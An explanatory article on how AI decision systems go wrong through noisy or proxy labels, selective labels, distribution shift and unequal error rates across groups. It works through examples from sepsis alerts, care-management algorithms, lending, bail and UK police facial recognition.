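# Errors specific to AI decision systems: how bias, distribution shift and miscalibration cause wrong decisions, and how to measure and disclose them

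## How AI decision systems work and how their errors are described

An AI decision system is a model trained on past cases, together with a rule that turns the model's output into a decision or recommendation about a new case. Banks use such systems to screen loan applications, employers to rank candidates, hospitals to identify patients who may be getting worse, welfare offices to choose claims for investigation, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. All of these systems make mistakes, some of which come from the records used to train the model, the way its developers trained it, or a change in the people it now scores, and have little to do with the nurse or judge who reads the output. The terms for these mistakes come from statistics, psychology and machine learning, and several of them, especially "bias", can mean different things in different fields.

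### From past records to an alert

A hypothetical hospital wants early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers collect the records of past patients. Each record describes the patient (age, temperature, heart rate, blood results) and includes a label, "had sepsis" or "did not", which is the recorded answer the model learns from.

A learning algorithm then searches a family of candidate formulas for one whose outputs fit the labels. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard formal version. The training data are N pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), where x describes a case and y is its label. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad an output is, given the label. The algorithm picks the formula h with the lowest average loss on the records:

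R_emp(h) = (1/N) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(x_N), y_N)]

The hospital wants to minimize the expected loss on future patients. The average loss on old records only estimates this, so the formula with the lowest average loss on the records is normally not the one that would do best on future patients. The estimate also assumes that past and future patients come from the same population. When they don't, for example because the hospital has opened a new ward or bought new monitors, the difference is called distribution shift.

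A new patient comes in, and the model computes a score of 0.22, meant as a 22% probability of sepsis. A hospital committee has set the system to sound an alert for any score above a threshold, say 0.15, so the alert sounds and a nurse checks on the patient. If the committee had chosen 0.25, the same score would not have triggered an alert.

People usually trust labels too much. A model trained to predict which patients had sepsis actually learns to predict which patients a doctor recorded as having it, and people who supply labels disagree with one another. Mayank Kejriwal, a computer scientist, described in Discover how he and his colleagues had several people independently answer questions from tests of common sense for AI models. They inferred that noise in the human answers could account for 4% to 10% of a system's performance, enough to cast doubt on a gap between one system at 85% and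 another at 91%. That figure doesn't carry over to hospital charts, but noisy labels are a concern there too.

Suppose the alert covers 10,000 patients a month, of whom 500 have sepsis. That share, 5%, is the base rate. The alert flags 80% of the ill patients (its sensitivity) and 10% of the others (its false positive rate), which gives these counts:

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
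| Alert | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

So the alert misses 100 patients with sepsis and raises 950 false alarms. Of the 1,350 patients it flags, 400 have sepsis, a positive predictive value of 29.6%, so about seven in ten alerts are false. False alarms outnumber correct alerts because there are nineteen times as many patients without sepsis as with it, and the alert flags 10% of them. On a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a positive predictive value of 66.7%.

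Overall accuracy is a limited guide to whether an alert is useful. This alert classifies 8,950 patients correctly, or 89.5%. An alert that never sounded would be useless, yet it would classify 95% of them correctly.

### Bias and noise

Those measures count yes-or-no errors. Where a judgement is a number, it also matters how far off it is and in what pattern.

The late psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained noise to Thought Economics using the example of a ruler. Repeated measurements of the same line with a very fine ruler differ slightly, and that variation is noise. If the ruler is also missing its first few millimetres, every reading is too long by the same amount. This is statistical bias, an average error in one direction that taking more readings does not remove.

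The two add up in a simple way. Write each error as b + d, where b is the average error over all judgements and d is how far this one departs from the average. Squaring gives b² + 2bd + d². Average that over all the judgements and the middle term vanishes, since the departures d average to zero. What remains is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

with noise measured as the standard deviation of the errors, their typical spread around the average. Kahneman drew a lesson from this on the podcast Clearer Thinking: the two kinds of error matter equally in principle, yet people who think about judgement think almost exclusively about bias.

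Suppose human assessors rate how ill patients are on a 100-point scale, and the true ratings become known later. The assessors rate 2 points too high on average, with a spread of 6 points. A machine rates 5 points too high on average, with a spread of 1 point.

- Human assessors: 2² + 6² = 4 + 36 = 40
- Machine: 5² + 1² = 25 + 1 = 26

The machine errs less in total. But 90% of the human figure is noise and 96% of the machine's is bias, and that changes what anyone can do about it. Averaging n independent judgements divides the squared noise by n and leaves the bias alone. Two assessors averaged together score 4 + 18 = 22, already better than the machine. Nine of them score 8. Nine runs of the machine score 25.1, so averaging has bought almost nothing. (The assessors do have to be independent. Nine doctors who discuss the patient first are closer to one doctor.)

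A constant bias in the machine's ratings is easy to correct once somebody has measured it. Subtracting 5 from every rating reduces the machine's mean squared error from 26 to 1. But measuring the bias requires the true ratings, and the correction works only if the bias is the same for everyone. Suppose the machine instead rates half the patients 5 points too high and the other half 5 points too low. Its average error is now zero, so there is no average bias to subtract, but its mean squared error is still 26. The formula counts all 26 as noise, even though the 5-point errors are systematic and averaging repeated runs would remove only 1. The split between bias and noise therefore depends on which cases the evaluator has pooled.

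### Uncertainty that more data would reduce

Even a model with no systematic error and no variance could not predict every patient's outcome. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from ignorance epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two examples. Uncertainty about whether a coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric, because no further information settles it in advance. A reader who knows no Swahili is just as unsure whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary can resolve it.

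Two patients may have identical charts, yet only one develops sepsis. A model that uses only the chart cannot get both right, and this uncertainty is called aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide the remaining uncertainty, called epistemic, into two kinds. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the family of formulas contains the right one. Approximation uncertainty arises because the records may be too few to identify the best formula in the family. More records reduce approximation uncertainty but not model uncertainty.

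Knowing whether uncertainty is aleatoric (due to chance) or epistemic (due to lack of knowledge) helps when a decision can wait. A hospital ward can wait an hour, order a test or hand the case to a specialist, and it can choose better if it knows what sort of information is missing. Bayesians often argue that the distinction doesn't matter when a decision must be made immediately, because a 20% chance should be treated the same way whatever its source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree about forced decisions but reply that many decisions aren't forced.

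The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on which inputs the model has. A new blood test may reveal a difference between the two patients whose charts were identical, in which case what looked like chance was ignorance. But a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problem is one of definition, because whether an uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

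The usual description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes also fails to specify which cases the data must cover. The preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample with two types of case, A and B. One hidden coin toss fixes the outcome of every type-B case, while each type-A outcome is a separate toss, independent of the hidden one. Training on a million type-A records leaves the uncertainty about type B at exactly one bit, where it started, but a single type-B record removes all of it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data reduces and a part that only data from elsewhere reduces.

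This is a toy example, and Young credits earlier writers with observing that the source of an uncertainty is distinct from whether it can be reduced. The extension to mixed data matters for hospitals. When a small share of the records is of type B, the number of records needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one record in 10,000 belongs to a child, adding a few thousand records in the usual mix will teach the model almost nothing about children. Developers also can't rely on the common way to measure this kind of ignorance, which is to train several models and see how much they disagree. Young proves that under one style of training, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the uncertainty stays the same.

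### Words for human error, and three sources of AI bias

Much of psychology's vocabulary for error goes back to James Reason. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, he originally used "error" for the failure of a planned action to go as intended and "mistake" for the use of a wrong plan. He split failures of execution into slips, which are failures of attention, and lapses, which are failures of memory. A nurse who types 71 for 17 has made a slip, one who forgets to repeat a blood pressure reading has had a lapse, and one who carefully follows the protocol for the wrong illness has made a mistake. *OntoPret* (2025), which applies Reason's scheme to people working with machines, also lists violations, such as deliberate shortcuts around a procedure.

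Cognitive bias is a systematic error in human judgment. One example is anchoring, where a doctor stays too close to the first diagnosis considered. Noise is variation between judgments of the same case, as when two doctors read the same chart differently. Researchers have measured noise in many professions.

Some terms for human error fit AI systems badly, because a model doesn't get tired or lose its place in a form. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that algorithms can remove noise and can also counteract cognitive biases, because they rely on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts. Solove and Matsumi quote him and disagree in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), arguing that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people and that bias often persists. Finding out how different the resulting errors are requires experiments that give people and machines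 the same cases. Researchers who borrow psychological terms tend to add a warning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses "cognitive errors" for observable flaws, such as overlooking a critical input, and explicitly does not assume human-like thought behind them.

A widely used scheme from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three sources of bias in AI (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, NIST Special Publication 1270).

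Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures that favour some social groups over others. It can arise when people simply follow the existing rules, even if nobody intends it. If doctors at the invented hospital have long ordered fewer blood tests for one group of patients, sepsis in that group will often have gone unrecorded, and the model will be trained on labels that miss those cases.

Statistical and computational bias arises when the sample doesn't represent the population, or when the method mishandles the data, for instance by fitting the training records too closely. Other examples are using a model on a different type of patient from the one it was trained on, and concept drift, which is a change over time in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

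Human bias is systematic error in how people use information, including the system's output. A NIST summary gives the example of a person's neighbourhood influencing how likely the authorities are to consider that person a suspect. Schwartz and colleagues also count automation complacency as a human bias, and they stress that human bias enters at every stage, from the decision to build a system to the way people act on its scores.

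"Bias" in this scheme is much broader than the b in the error formula. Schwartz and colleagues include the narrow sense, a systematic distortion as opposed to random error that balances out, but say it doesn't cover the full range of risks. This seems right, because a model can reproduce its labels with no statistical bias and still be badly wrong about patients if the labels are wrong.

### Machine-specific errors, and an objection

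A machine-specific error is a wrong decision caused by a system's data, training or conditions of use, and not by the judgement of the person using it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce an example in which the user was not at fault. A model that sorts film reviews had correctly classed a scathing review as negative. After someone changed "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie", the model classed the review as positive.

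An obvious objection to calling errors machine-specific is that people make the other decisions behind a system, as Meyer (2024) argues in detail in *Doing AI*. People choose the data sources, the months and regions to include, which cases to exclude as outliers, the algorithm and its settings, and how to present the results, often without working out how each choice affects the outcome. These choices can change the findings. Meyer cites a project in which twenty-nine research groups used the same data to test whether footballers with darker skin get more red cards. About two-thirds found a significant effect in the expected direction and a third did not. If competent analysts can differ that much over one dataset, errors described as machine-specific start to look like the result of human decisions that nobody recorded.

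That correctly describes how these systems come about, but the term is still worth keeping because it identifies the cause of an error without settling who is responsible. Classifications of failure routinely differ in what they sort by. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) contrasts human factors research, which looks for the failure in the structure of a person's action, with a catalogue of AI incidents that sorts them by the harm they did. Looking for the cause is useful because it shows a hospital what to fix. Even with a perfectly attentive nurse on the ward, the alert would miss the same 100 ill patients, so more training for nurses won't reduce that number. New records, a different model or a lower threshold might, and people will have to supply them.

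Distinguishing cause from responsibility also helps avoid blaming people for errors they didn't cause. Meyer borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when the system fails because of their place in the process, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A nurse who signs off on every alert can be blamed this way without having caused any of the errors.

Some errors have both a human cause and a system cause. Suppose a nurse silences a true alert after weeks in which seven alerts in ten were false. She misjudged that patient's alert, but the threshold a committee chose, which produced 950 false alarms a month, is also part of the explanation. An evaluator can record both causes, but the hospital or a court will still have to decide how much of the blame is hers.

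## Deciding what counts as a wrong decision

The hypothetical sepsis alert's error counts, 100 missed patients and 950 false alarms, are correct only if the hospital's list of who had sepsis is correct. An evaluator has to choose such a list, or some other standard, before counting errors. Even correctly recorded labels can measure the wrong thing, and some cases have no label.

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, advises evaluators to write down the ideal target before working with any data. The ideal target is the information most useful to the person deciding, such as which patients need extra care. The actual target is what the label records, and Brookings, a policy research institute, calls the gap between the two targets "label choice bias."

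Even a perfectly recorded outcome is a poor guide to whether a single decision was good. Suppose a bank lends to someone with a steady job and no debts, who then falls ill and defaults. The bank lost money, but its decision was sensible given what it knew. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study of how to assess decisions, objects to scoring them by results for this reason. Decisions could instead be scored against a key of correct choices, but the study reports that its authors could not credibly produce one for their own experiment. Over thousands of loans, luck mostly averages out (unless a recession hits all the borrowers at once), so default rates can still be a fair way to compare two lending rules, though they can't show that a particular loan was a mistake.

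### When the label stands in for something else

The best-known example comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial algorithms help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

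*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these tools at a large academic hospital, using scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers also had the tool's inputs, the label its makers had chosen and the patients' later medical records, whereas outsiders usually have to guess how a commercial system works.

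Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same scores, so the gap did not depend on counting diagnoses.

The algorithm did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending over the year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An evaluator who compared the scores with the label would have passed the system.

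Spending is a plausible stand-in for illness because sicker people generally receive more care, but it also depends on whether a person can see a doctor and what the doctor does. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than white patients' care. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients, but do not establish how much each contributes. Whatever the cause, a model that correctly predicts this lower spending will give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient.

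The researchers then estimated how this affected admissions. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the simulation used health records from the year the algorithm was predicting, this increase is a measure of the gap, not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

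In a more practical test, the researchers trained new models in the same way and changed only the label. One model predicted total spending, another predicted avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays), and a third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Among patients held back from training, the highest-scoring 3% were 14.1% Black when the label was total spending and 26.7% Black when it was chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for the total-spending model, the largest difference in performance that the researchers found.

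The number of recorded chronic conditions is also only a proxy for health. Patients who rarely see a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on file, and Black patients in this sample made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94). The true gap in health may therefore have been larger than the recorded one. The manufacturer had some justification for predicting cost, since saving money was one of the programme's aims. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, so even a hospital that aimed only to save money might have done better to predict avoidable spending.

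A proxy label also changes which inputs a model should have. Suppose people who live far from a clinic spend less on care but are no healthier. Adding distance as an input would improve predictions of spending but worsen the ranking by need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) re-examines the care-management case to study this choice of inputs. If accuracy rises after such a change, an evaluator should check whether the model has become better at predicting need or only at predicting spending.

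### When the labels answer a different question

Some decisions apply a rule. A moderator decides whether a comment breaks a forum's guidelines, and a school decides whether an outfit breaks its dress code. No later event, like a loan default, shows whether the decision was right, so the target is the judgement that a person applying the rule would reach.

As a shortcut, developers can ask people simple questions of fact, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, and have software apply a rule to the answers. In principle, this should give the same result as asking people whether the comment breaks the rule.

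Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that it doesn't. They wrote four fictional codes: a dress code, a school meals policy, a building's rules on dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they took 2,000 images or short texts and collected 20 answers per item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, online workers who hadn't seen the code said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any of the three. In the normative condition, other workers read the code and said whether the item broke it.

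The factual labels produced more violations under all four codes. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference is not fully explained by the people judging violations knowing more about the setting. When the researchers told another factual group about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, the group's answers still differed from the normative ones.

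The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the normative labels as the standard. Under all four codes, models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often found violations where the normative labels recorded none. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.54%, compared with 2.12% for switching to a larger model, although the comment models varied a lot in performance.

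One explanation, which Balagopalan and colleagues suggest but did not test directly, is that people give the benefit of the doubt when somebody might suffer for their answer. Wrongly calling a skirt short is only a poor description, but wrongly calling it a violation could get a pupil into trouble.

One could argue that the lenient judges are the ones making the mistake. If the rule forbids sugary meals and the meal is sugary, a model that flags it applies the rule more faithfully than a person who lets it go. The researchers leave open whether people should establish the facts first or reach a judgement and then justify it, and they note that juries don't usually report factual findings before giving a verdict. Data can't settle which standard is right, but an evaluator can find out which one the school has promised its pupils. If teachers used to judge the clothes and the school says nothing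 has changed, a model trained on factual labels will probably be stricter than the teachers were.

The experiment used invented rules and online workers, so the size of the effect could differ for trained inspectors or magistrates. It is also hard to tell how common the problem is. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely use factual labels for such systems, but they found only a few documented cases because developers seldom disclose what they asked the people who labelled their data.

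Developers could instead train on past rulings, which at least address the right question, but the people who made those rulings may have been wrong. The same problem arises in newer systems where a language model reads similar past cases before deciding a new one. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested the language model DeepSeek by giving it the same past cases marked either "approve" or "deny". On 65 borderline public-policy cases, the "approve" marks raised its approvals by 11.5 percentage points relative to the "deny" marks (uncertainty interval 2.2 to 20.9). On 44 cases that the model always denied when it saw no past cases, the marks made almost no difference. So in close cases, even an incorrect past ruling can influence a new one.

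### When outcomes exist only for some cases

A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Medical statisticians have long studied a related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, notes that testing depends on the patient's characteristics, the doctor's judgement and the hospital's resources. The patients with a confirmed diagnosis are therefore not a random sample of those the model will score.

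Suppose a lender tries out a new model on last year's applicants. The model would approve 600 of them. The lender had approved 500 of these people at the time, and 35 defaulted. It had turned down the other 100, so nobody knows what they would have done. The default rate among the 500 is 7%, but the rate for all 600 could be anywhere between two extremes:

- None of the 100 would have defaulted: 35 / 600 = 5.8%
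- All of the 100 would have defaulted: (35 + 100) / 600 = 22.5%

The range is 16.7 percentage points wide, equal to the share of the 600 applicants with no outcome. Testing the model on ten times as many applicants would not narrow the range if that share stayed the same.

The lender would probably prefer to report 7%, but that assumes the 100 rejected applicants would have repaid as often as the 500 approved ones. A weaker assumption, which statisticians call missing at random, is that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded details would have repaid equally often. The lender could then estimate the missing outcomes from similar applicants it approved. Even this assumption fails if loan officers rejected people for reasons they never wrote down, such as an evasive phone call.

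A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose the lender's old rule also approved 600 people, of whom 54 defaulted. Both rules approve 500 of the same people, 35 of whom defaulted, so the other 100 approved under the old rule included 19 defaulters. The new model would replace those 100 with the 100 whom the lender turned down, so it has the lower default rate if fewer than 19 of them would have defaulted. A 19% default rate is 2.7 times the 7% rate among the 500, and the lender can consider whether its old officers were good enough at spotting bad risks for the people they turned down to default that often.

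Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply this reasoning to accuracy and fairness together. They ask whether any possible set of missing outcomes could justify keeping the current algorithm. If none could, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups they compare and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Without assumptions about selection, this result holds only for particular measures of accuracy and fairness. The paper is a preliminary draft and does not yet include its empirical applications.

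Evaluators who ignore the missing cases get misleading results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit models in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented the models' accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

The missing cases distort training too. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model multiplies one input x by a weight and accepts anyone whose result is zero or more. With any positive weight, it accepts only people with x = 1, all of whom turn out well. When the developers retrain it on the people it accepted, the best fit is always the largest weight they allow, because the data exclude the rejected people, the only ones whose outcomes could count against that weight.

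*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compares an algorithm with judges who decide on bail in New York City. The comparison has a selective labels problem, because when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. The paper addresses this by using differences in how many defendants each judge releases.

As an invented example, suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The outcomes of all 90 people released by the lenient judges are known, and 18 of them fail to return to court. The algorithm ranks these 90 by risk and hypothetically jails the ten riskiest. If seven of those ten were among the 18, 11 failures remain among the other 80. The researchers can compare this with the 14 failures among the 80 people whom the strict judges released. Both groups are the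 same size, and the comparison doesn't require outcomes for anyone who was in jail.

This works only if lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, a reasonable assumption where courts assign cases more or less at random. It also requires that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using information the algorithm lacks, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. Otherwise the algorithm's results would partly reflect the lenient judges' skill, because it starts from a group they have already screened. The method can test only rules stricter than the most lenient judges, because there are no outcomes for the people those judges jailed.

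Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the potential gains were large. In one policy simulation, the algorithm reduced crime (which in their study includes missing a court date) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. They also noted that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violence in particular or racial equality. A judge who seems to be making errors may therefore be pursuing a different goal, and better data on outcomes would not remove this difficulty.

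### Checks, and what each can miss

Obermeyer and colleagues ran the most useful check for a proxy label. They took people with equal scores and compared them on a second outcome that was closer to the real aim. This check can fail if both outcomes are wrong in the same way. For example, a hospital that compares spending with recorded diagnoses will overlook people who are ill but have never seen a doctor.

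It also helps to look at the inputs a model relies on most. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these is relevant to stroke, but all are signs that a person uses a lot of health care. Odd predictors are a good reason for suspicion, but their absence is little evidence that a model is sound. The care-management algorithm, for example, used diagnoses, medications and past costs, which all look sensible.

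If several labels are available, developers can compare them before building a full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for doing this with small samples. The paper reports that, in a test on 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, AEquity identified the least biased label among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. This is encouraging, although earlier research had already shown which of the three it should choose. Such comparisons are also limited to labels that have been recorded.

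For systems that apply rules, Balagopalan and colleagues recommend a test set in which people directly judge whether a rule was broken, in the setting where the model will work. Several people should judge each item so that any disagreement is visible. The test still depends on who these people are. If they share a prejudice with whoever labelled the training data, the model will do well on the test and the prejudice will go unnoticed.

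When outcomes are missing, an evaluator should begin with the range from best to worst case, because it needs no assumptions. If half the cases have no outcome, though, the range will be 50 percentage points wide and probably useless. A common next step, explored in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), is to have a second model predict the missing outcomes. That model also has to learn from people who were accepted, so its predictions are least reliable for the applicants who differ most from them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* also separates outcomes that exist but are hidden, such as an undiagnosed illness that a later test could reveal, from those that never come into being, such as repayment of a loan that nobody made.

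Standard statistical corrections give more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. They fail for any kind of applicant the lender has never approved. De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often cannot deal with selective labels, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. They propose filling in some of the missing labels using cases on which experts consistently agree. These labels will be wrong if the experts all make the same mistake.

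Letting some cases through at random gives better evidence. Suppose the lender in the example had made loans to a random 50 of the 100 rejected applicants, and six had defaulted. The possible default rate for all 600 applicants would have narrowed from 5.8%–22.5% to 6.8%–15.2%. Because the 50 were chosen at random, the lender could also estimate that about 12 of the 100 would default, well under the 19 at which the new model stops being better. This costs money, and 50 loans are too few to show how the model does on unusual applicants.

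The treatment a patient receives can determine whether anyone ever observes a recovery, and doctors can't make treatment decisions at random just to complete a dataset. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem in predictions of neurological recovery. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients with a known outcome. For the others, it compares the model's predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened, and it acknowledges that these guesses are imperfect. A model that agrees with the experts may be making the same mistakes, and no outcome will ever be recorded that could reveal them.

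## Measuring whether errors fall unequally on groups

A system trained on correct labels can still make far more mistakes about older patients than younger ones, or about immigrants than citizens. This can happen even when developers remove age, race and nationality from the inputs.

### How unequal errors arise from sound labels

A learning algorithm minimizes the average loss over all its records, so a small group has little influence on the formula it produces. Suppose a hospital trains its sepsis model on 9,500 patients under 80 and 500 over 80. Sepsis tends to raise the temperature of the younger patients but often lowers that of the older ones. Giving more weight to fever might remove 95 errors among the younger patients (1% of that group) and add 50 among the older ones (10%). Total errors would fall by 45, so the algorithm would make the change.

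Withholding the patients' ages doesn't help. If nothing else in the chart reveals who is over 80, the model has to apply one rule to everybody, and adding records of older patients only shifts the compromise between the two age groups. A model that uses age can learn a separate rule for the over-80s, but it has only 500 patients to learn from, and an estimate from 500 has about 4.4 times the random error of one from 9,500.

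Some groups also have less information on file. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 with sepsis. Everyone in one group has a blood test, which separates 250 patients with a 60% risk from 750 with a risk of about 7%. Nobody in the other group has the test, so the model can only give each of them a score of 20%. With a threshold of 15%, the system catches 150 of the 200 ill patients in the tested group and raises false alarms for 100 of the other 800. In the untested group, it flags everyone. If the hospital raises the threshold to 25%, nothing changes for the tested group, but the system misses every ill patient in the untested one. The scores are accurate probabilities for both groups, yet the groups have very different error rates at both thresholds.

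Proxies, or stand-in variables, cause a different problem. Suppose welfare applicants who often move house make more mistakes on their forms, and a model therefore gives them higher risk scores. If members of one group move often because they rent on short leases, the model will also give high scores to the careful applicants among them, and will wrongly flag more of them than of careful applicants in other groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, found that a welfare model in Rotterdam scored people partly on the languages they spoke. Deleting such an input may achieve little, because district, family size and work history can carry much of the same information. An evaluator therefore needs data on group membership even if the model must not use it, and the bias audits that some laws now require depend on someone having recorded that data.

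### Comparing error rates: UK police facial recognition

An evaluator should choose the groups before seeing any results, since anyone who tries enough groups will find a gap somewhere. The evaluator must also decide which cases to analyze separately. In a study of the hiring company pymetrics, for example, pooling different jobs hid disparities.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) illustrates the rest of the procedure. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that police use to compare a picture of an unknown person with custody photographs in the Police National Database. It compared Asian, Black and white people, the largest groups in both the population and the arrest records. It also compared men with women, and four age bands with each other. It took pictures of 401 participants and searched for them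 among about 180,000 custody images, roughly 30,000 for each combination of ethnicity and gender.

In searches where the participant's own picture was not in the database, any match was false. The table shows the percentage of these searches that returned at least one false match. A higher threshold requires a closer resemblance.

| | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |
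| Black men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Everyone | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women, but both averages combine very different rates. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, while white women had almost no false matches. An evaluator who compared only ethnic groups, or only women with men, would have missed that the errors mostly affected Black women and, to a lesser extent, Asian people of both sexes.

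Dividing people this finely leaves few in each subgroup, so every rate needs a confidence interval. The rate for Black women comes from 60 participants and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. The interval should reflect the number of people, not the number of pictures, because repeated tests of the same person are not independent. For example, a woman who resembles someone on the watchlist may be wrongly matched each time she walks past a camera. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which describes a later test of live cameras, calculates a rate for each participant and then averages those rates.

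Making many comparisons also produces spurious findings. If an evaluator makes 12 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and no groups really differ, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold here to 0.42%. The National Physical Laboratory made 12 main comparisons of the Cognitec software and judged that a correction was unnecessary. That is reasonable for the gaps in false matches between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men, where the p-values (the chance of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference) were below 0.1%. But the gap between women and men as a whole had a p-value of 2.5%, and the gap between age bands had one of 0.5%, just above the corrected threshold, so neither would be significant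 after the correction. Bonferroni is strict and can hide real differences, so it would be reasonable to report both gaps as tentative.

The threshold greatly affected all of these gaps. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 raised sensitivity from 99.0% to 99.8% and false matches from 2.7% to 32.6% of searches. According to a Home Office *Summary* (2025), the software finds over 99% of true matches at the setting police use, and trained staff must check every potential match and look for other evidence. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

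A false match in these searches usually endangers someone other than the person in the picture, by putting somebody whose custody photograph is on file on a list of possible suspects. Doughty Street Chambers, which has a barrister acting for the man, describes his arrest in January 2026 for a burglary 100 miles from where he was at the time. To see who would end up on such lists, the National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches to match national arrest figures. Black women would then account for about 1% of searches but 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70, while white men would account for 69% of searches and 29% of false candidates. White men would still be the largest group of wrongly listed people, so an evaluator who reported only counts would miss the disparity.

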